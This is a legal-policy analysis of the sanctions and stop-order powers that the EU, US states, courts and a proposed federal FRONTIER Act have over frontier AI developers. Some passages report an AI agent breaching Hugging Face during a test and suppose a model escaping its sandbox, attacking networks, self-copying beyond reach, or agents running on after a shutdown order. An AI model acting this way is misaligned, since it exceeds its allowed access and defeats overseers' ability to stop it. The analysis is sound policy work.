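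A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model is such a system. If the chatbot breaks the rules for AI systems, for instance by not telling users that they are talking to a machine, the AI Office can order a correction and charge the company €10 million a day in the €73 billion example. As a last resort against a serious risk, it can also require internet companies to restrict access to the service. But if the Commission asks the developer to withdraw the underlying model because of a risk of catastrophic misuse, and the developer refuses, the Commission can only impose a fine.

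A single 3% fine equals about 11 days of the company's turnover, however long the company refuses. The Commission could presumably make another request and fine the company again, but it would need new preliminary findings and have to wait another 21 days. The EU has therefore attached its strongest coercive sanction to the less dangerous failure. This gap would matter a great deal if a developer had decided to keep refusing, though it may matter little if the developer wants good relations with its regulator.

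### California and New York

Two American states have laws aimed at frontier developers. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

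| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who can sue for penalties | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to order a developer to stop | None | None |

California Business and Professions Code *§ 22757.15* (2025) penalizes a developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report a serious incident or breaks its own published safety framework. None of these violations involves defying an order, because neither state's law lets a regulator order a developer to withdraw a model. A developer that released a dangerous model in breach of its own framework could owe $1 million and still keep selling the model.

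The attorneys general of California and New York can get a stop order indirectly, by asking a court for an injunction under California's unfair competition law or an older New York statute on persistent illegality in business. A developer that disobeyed the injunction would risk contempt. No attorney general appears to have tried this for a breach of either state's AI law.

### The injunction sought in San Francisco

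Private groups can also sue under California's unfair competition law. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one.

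The nonprofits may well lose, because a judge could decide that a choice this large belongs to legislators. If the nonprofits won, the five companies would for the first time face a stop order that a court could enforce through contempt.

Contempt would add almost nothing financially, because California usually caps the fine at $1,000. A separate statute lets public prosecutors seek up to $6,000 for each day that someone intentionally violates an injunction under the unfair competition law, or about $2.2 million for a full year of violations. SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation looks large by comparison.

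Jail is the more serious threat. A chief executive who knew of the injunction and approved a forbidden training run could get five days in jail for each act of contempt. Wilfully disobeying the terms of a court order "as written" is also a misdemeanour in California, punishable by up to six months in jail.

The wording of the injunction would make either charge hard to prove. Suppose a company trains a model that writes better software than its predecessor but answers biology questions less accurately. Whether it is "more capable" depends on which abilities one counts, so the order might be too unclear to enforce. The nonprofits would have a better chance of enforcing a limit on the computing power used in training, or on scores in named tests.

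The nonprofits would also struggle to get an order that both stays in force during an appeal and can be enforced by coercive imprisonment. A judge could use coercive imprisonment to enforce a command to switch off a training run, but not a prohibition on training. California law, however, automatically suspends such a command while the defendant appeals, whereas a prohibition usually stays in force.

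A company that believed the injunction was unconstitutional would also have more freedom to disobey it in California than in most of the country. Since 1968, California courts have let people accused of contempt argue that the order was unconstitutional or beyond the judge's power. If the company managed to move the case to federal court, the collateral bar rule would apply, and the court could impose coercive fines without a fixed ceiling. A fine that kept doubling, like Twitter's, would deter a frontier developer far more than $6,000 a day.

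Other plaintiffs want narrower orders. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

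### Voluntary commitments

The main federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, creates no order that a company could defy. AI companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company that misses that deadline will have broken a promise, but it will owe no penalty and no court can hold it in contempt.

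Other laws can make a promise enforceable to some extent. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive and order the company to stop making it. If the company had written the commitment into its SB 53 framework, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it. The European Commission can go further and make a developer's commitments on a serious risk legally binding.

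The administration can also pressure a company that declines to cooperate. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if a developer stayed out, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

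OpenAI's behaviour that month supports this view. It had received no order, but at the government's request it released a new model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It announced the decision on 26 June, while Fable was still offline.

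## A proposed emergency order, worked through from service to prosecution

Congress has never passed a law specifically allowing an official to shut down a dangerous AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on export controls. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would create that power, with its own penalties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

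The bill may change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, which would let states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one. The full text was still unreleased ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but President Trump could still veto the bill.

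### What the Secretary could order

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would apply to any company that has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue.

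A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

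The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires only that the risk exist now, even if the harm might be years away. A court might hesitate to abandon the usual meaning of "imminent", but the definition gives the Secretary a good argument for acting early.

The procedure has four stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
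2. The developer has ten days from service to request a hearing before the Secretary or a hearing officer whom the Secretary chooses. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time.
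4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence.

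The deadlines also constrain the Secretary. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day, the Secretary has until day 40 to decide and then five more days to issue a final order. If the Secretary never decides, no final order can follow, and the developer is no longer bound by the emergency order on day 45. The Secretary must also withdraw an order once the risk has passed.

An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and its successors. It also binds anyone else who knows about the order and helps them do what it forbids. An engineer who reads the order and keeps running the model could therefore owe a civil penalty personally.

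### Ten days of disobedience

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the test involved a model OpenAI had not released.

Suppose another developer has an unreleased model that keeps breaking out of its test environment and attacking other companies' networks. The developer's engineers also use the model to write software for its successor. The Secretary serves a provisional order requiring the company to stop all internal use immediately. The chief executive thinks the danger is exaggerated and tells the engineers to keep using it.

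On the ninth day an employee reports the company to the Commerce Department. The Attorney General, who brings any lawsuit under section 8, goes to court the next morning. A judge issues a temporary restraining order that afternoon, and the company switches the model off after disobeying the Secretary for ten days.

| Route | Maximum | What the government must prove | Standard of proof | Who decides | How soon |
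|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $100 million for one continuing violation | The company broke the order | Preponderance | Jury on liability, judge on the amount | Probably over a year |
| Injunction | No payment | The company broke the order or is about to | Probably preponderance | Judge | Hours or days |
| Civil contempt, if the company had ignored the injunction | No fixed limit | The company broke a clear injunction | Clear and convincing evidence | Judge | Days or weeks |
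| Prosecuting the company | $1 million, or $10 million if each day is a separate crime | The company wilfully broke the order | Beyond reasonable doubt | Jury | Probably over a year |
| Prosecuting the chief executive | The same fines, and ten years in prison per violation | The executive wilfully broke the order or directed others to | Beyond reasonable doubt | Jury | Probably over a year |

The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The government does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the order.

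Only the injunction works quickly enough to stop the model. Judges usually want proof of irreparable harm before they grant one, but under section 8 the judge must order compliance as soon as the government shows a past or impending breach. The company then risks contempt, and a judge could set a coercive fine well above $10 million a day.

The criminal fine is surprisingly small. The rule that counts each day separately applies only to the civil penalty. Prosecutors could try to charge ten crimes, but the company would reply that it made one decision and committed one crime, for which the maximum fine is $1 million. The civil penalty for a single day could reach ten times that amount. The general federal statute on fines might raise the criminal maximum to twice the company's gain, but a jury would first have to put a value on ten days of internal software work.

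Prosecution therefore mainly adds the prospect of prison. The case against the chief executive in this example would be strong, because the executive read the order and gave a direct instruction to ignore it.

### What $10 million a day means to a large developer

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. Its daily revenue was:

$17 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $185 million

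The maximum penalty of $10 million a day is about 5.4% of Anthropic's daily revenue, or what the company takes in every 78 minutes. A year earlier, when its quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the same penalty would have been about two-thirds of its daily revenue. A fixed sum can quickly become outdated in this industry. The EU's ceiling for periodic penalties on AI systems, 5% of average daily turnover, would give a similar figure for Anthropic today but rise as the company grew.

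Revenue is not the same as the gain from disobeying, though, since internal use does not earn anything directly. Its value lies in speeding up the next model. Suppose that losing the current model for ten days would delay its successor by ten days, and that the successor will increase revenue by 10%. For a company of Anthropic's size, the delay would cost:

10% × $185 million × 10 days = $185 million

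If half of that revenue went to computing and other costs, the company would gain about $93 million by disobeying, slightly less than the $100 million maximum penalty. A small chance of not getting caught would make defiance profitable.

By contrast, a $100 million penalty might bankrupt a start-up with no revenue, which Section 8 covers if it has started training a large enough model.

The Secretary could increase the possible penalty by listing separate restrictions in the order, such as bans on using the model for coding, for research and for running experiments. If breaking each of these three bans counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million a day. The developer would argue that it had committed a single violation, and the bill does not say how to count violations.

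### Breaking an order that no court has reviewed

The ten days in the example all fall under the provisional order. No court may review or suspend such an order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the developer may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. The developer could lose its model for 45 days on the Secretary's decision alone, more than twice as long as the shutdown in June 2026. The Secretary can't then issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

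The bill makes an exception for a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. The exception does not clearly cover a developer that accepts the power is valid but claims the Secretary used it to punish the company for criticising the President. A judge would probably still hear the case, because the developer could rely on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress must make its intent clear before courts will read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

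Other defences are more doubtful. When the Attorney General seeks an injunction, the company might argue that its model never met the definition of a catastrophic risk. The bill expressly bars a company from contesting the validity of a *final* order in an enforcement action but has no matching rule for provisional orders, so the company could argue that Congress left this defence open. The government would answer that a court with no jurisdiction to review a provisional order cannot consider its validity as a defence either. The government's reading fits the text better, but it would require a judge to enforce an order without being allowed to review its validity.

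Prosecuting the chief executive would be riskier for the government, because a hearing before the Secretary's own officer is not the judicial review that *Mendoza-Lopez* requires. Prosecutors should wait until the Secretary has issued a final order, because the court in Washington can then rule on the provisional order as well. The executive could still object that this review came too late to help anyone decide whether to obey.

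### Whether a jury may hear that a final order was wrong

A developer that breaks a final order has a weaker position, since it could have challenged the order in court. The judge would ask only whether the Secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably, and would not reassess how dangerous the model was.

If the developer is later prosecuted, it may want to tell the jury that the order was wrong. Under the bill, the validity of a final order "may not be reexamined in an action under subsection (m)". Subsection (m) contains the civil penalty, the Attorney General's power to sue and the criminal offence, so the bar on reexamination might cover all three.

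But lawyers do not usually call a criminal prosecution an "action", and subsection (m) uses that word only for the Attorney General's civil suit. Courts also normally resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. However, the bar appears under the heading "Enforcement proceedings", which is broad enough to include a prosecution.

Congress could state in a few words that the bar covers criminal trials. The Supreme Court allowed a similar arrangement in *Yakus*, and a developer with a real opportunity to challenge the order in Washington would struggle to show that the bar was unfair. The jury would then decide whether the executive wilfully broke the order, without hearing evidence on whether the model had been dangerous.

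### Proving secret internal use

The Commerce Department could easily catch a company that kept selling a banned model to the public. Internal use is much harder to detect, because the model runs on the company's own servers and only its employees see the results.

Section 8 gives the Secretary no power to inspect those servers or demand records from them. Another section would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed body that assesses their safety measures. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, this body could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The requirement would cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. No outsider would have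 a right to check whether a smaller company was obeying an emergency order.

Investigators might notice that the company's data centre was using as much electricity as before, but this would be weak evidence of defiance because the same chips could be running an older model that the order allows. Server logs would be better evidence if they recorded which model answered each request, but the company controls the logs. The government could demand them once it had sued or opened a grand jury investigation, though it would need some reason to do either.

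That reason would most likely come from an employee, as in the example. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious weakness in a law that bans conduct only insiders can see. Obernolte has a separate bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but it has been in committee since May 2025.

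The Secretary could also write the order to make a breach easier to prove. A restriction may depend on whether the developer has particular safeguards in place, so the Secretary could ban internal use only on machines that do not send a tamper-proof log to the department. Running the model without the log would then be a breach, whatever the engineers were using it for.

AI agents can keep working for days after someone starts them. If the chief executive tells everyone to stop and a forgotten agent carries on, the company has probably broken the order, but nobody has done so wilfully. If the executive knows about the agent and leaves it running, a jury could convict.

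The hardest case is a model that has escaped and copied itself to computers the developer cannot reach. Section 8 has no defence for a company that is unable to comply. The developer could argue that it is not "using" a model it is trying to shut down. If that argument failed, the developer would have to hope that the judge set a low penalty.

### Models trained on the banned model

A developer might obey the order but build a replacement from the banned model. Under the bill, an order therefore automatically covers any version that the developer makes by modifying the model's weights, for example through further training or by merging it with another model. It also covers a new model if the developer creates it after the order is served and trains it "in substantial part" on the banned model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

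The bill gives no test for "substantial". Suppose the developer trains a new model on 20 trillion words of ordinary text and 200 billion words of worked solutions that the banned model wrote before the order. The solutions make up about 1% of the training data, but they might account for most of the new model's skill at hacking. The developer would argue that the solutions are a small share of the data, and the government would argue that they gave the model much of its ability. Experts could test the government's theory by training another copy without the solutions, but at this scale that could be extremely expensive.

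Other cases fall outside the wording. If the banned model wrote the software that trains its successor, the successor has not learned from the banned model's outputs in the usual sense. A model that was half trained when the Secretary served the order may not count as one "developed after service".

In a civil case, the government has to show only that the order probably covers the new model. In a criminal trial, uncertainty about whether it does could easily give the jury a reasonable doubt, and a developer that had taken careful legal advice could deny acting wilfully. The Secretary can avoid the problem by amending the order to name the new model, but only if the Secretary knows that the model exists. Anyone who used the model after the amendment could no longer claim to be unsure whether the order covered it.

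### Weights that the developer has already released

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. An emergency order could require the developer to take the files down and stop hosting the model, but it would not remove copies already on other people's computers. Someone who downloaded the model last month and runs it independently is not acting in concert with the developer, so the order does not bind that person.

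The Secretary might be able to serve a separate order on a company that modifies the downloaded model. The bill counts the computing power used in the original training towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so the company could arguably become a frontier developer after a little extra training. The Secretary would still need to find each company, and many users are anonymous or abroad.

The civil penalty fits this kind of breach badly. Suppose a developer defies an order by publishing the weights, then deletes the file an hour later. Thousands of people have copies, but the breach has arguably lasted only one day, which would limit the penalty to $10 million. The developer in the earlier example could owe ten times as much for internal use that stopped completely when someone switched off the model. The government could argue that the violation continues as long as copies circulate, but a court might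 well disagree.

No injunction could undo the release either. The threat of ten years in prison would matter more here than for any other breach, because a sanction is useful only if it deters the person about to carry out the release.

### Rival proposals

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order would owe up to $20 million a day. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before January.

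The higher penalty would apply to fewer models. As Broadband Breakfast explains, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that occur outside structured testing. The bill might therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach or the developer in the ten-day example.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The judge could grant the order only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, with the harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the draft expresses the framework it published earlier in 2026.

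| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Sanction for ten days' defiance |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Up to $100 million for one continuing violation, plus possible prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $200 million |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Contempt, with no fixed maximum |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is slower, because the government must persuade a judge before it can stop anything. But a developer that refuses to comply after the judge has ruled is defying a court. The judge could impose a doubling fine, and the collateral bar rule would apply if prosecutors charged criminal contempt. The problems with unreviewed provisional orders would mostly disappear.

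Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader powers in a November 2026 essay. He wants the government to be able to block risky training and developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would restrict internal use, so enforcing it would raise the same problem of finding out what a company does on its own servers.

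New York legislators are also considering daily penalties. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation of its safety rules and up to $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. The original version of the FRONTIER Act might have blocked parts of that law, but Trahan's revision would probably preserve any of those parts that were stricter than the federal rules.

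### Too easy to misuse, or too weak

The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee who works for the President. Under section 8, the Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that official and may ignore the advice. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without a technical assessment and does not have to publish the order. The order can also single out particular customers or uses. A Secretary with a grudge could shut down one company's best model for 45 days while its rivals caught up.

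The bill has some protections against this. Congress would receive a copy of every order and the reasons for it within three days. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order, which is much more than Anthropic says it received in June.

Section 8 would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop an official who tried another way. An administration might get around this limit by giving a different reason, such as espionage. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Even so, a developer worried about political misuse would probably be safer under section 8 than under the export-control powers the government used in June.

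Other critics think the government would act too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI models, welcomed the bill but wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill provides civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its ordinary safety duties, but the power to stop a model depends on the definition of imminent risk.

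The two groups of critics have opposing stakes in how courts read that definition. If courts read "present or impending" literally, the Secretary can act long before any harm is close, which would answer much of Fathom's objection but make misuse easier. A narrow reading would make misuse harder but leave more of Fathom's objection unanswered. Allowing a judge to review a provisional order within a few days would reduce the danger of misuse without delaying the order.

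Under either reading, the Secretary may issue an order but does not have to, even if an independent verifier reports an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary issues one and the developer ignores it, the Attorney General can decline to sue. Section 8 gives states and private groups no way to step in.
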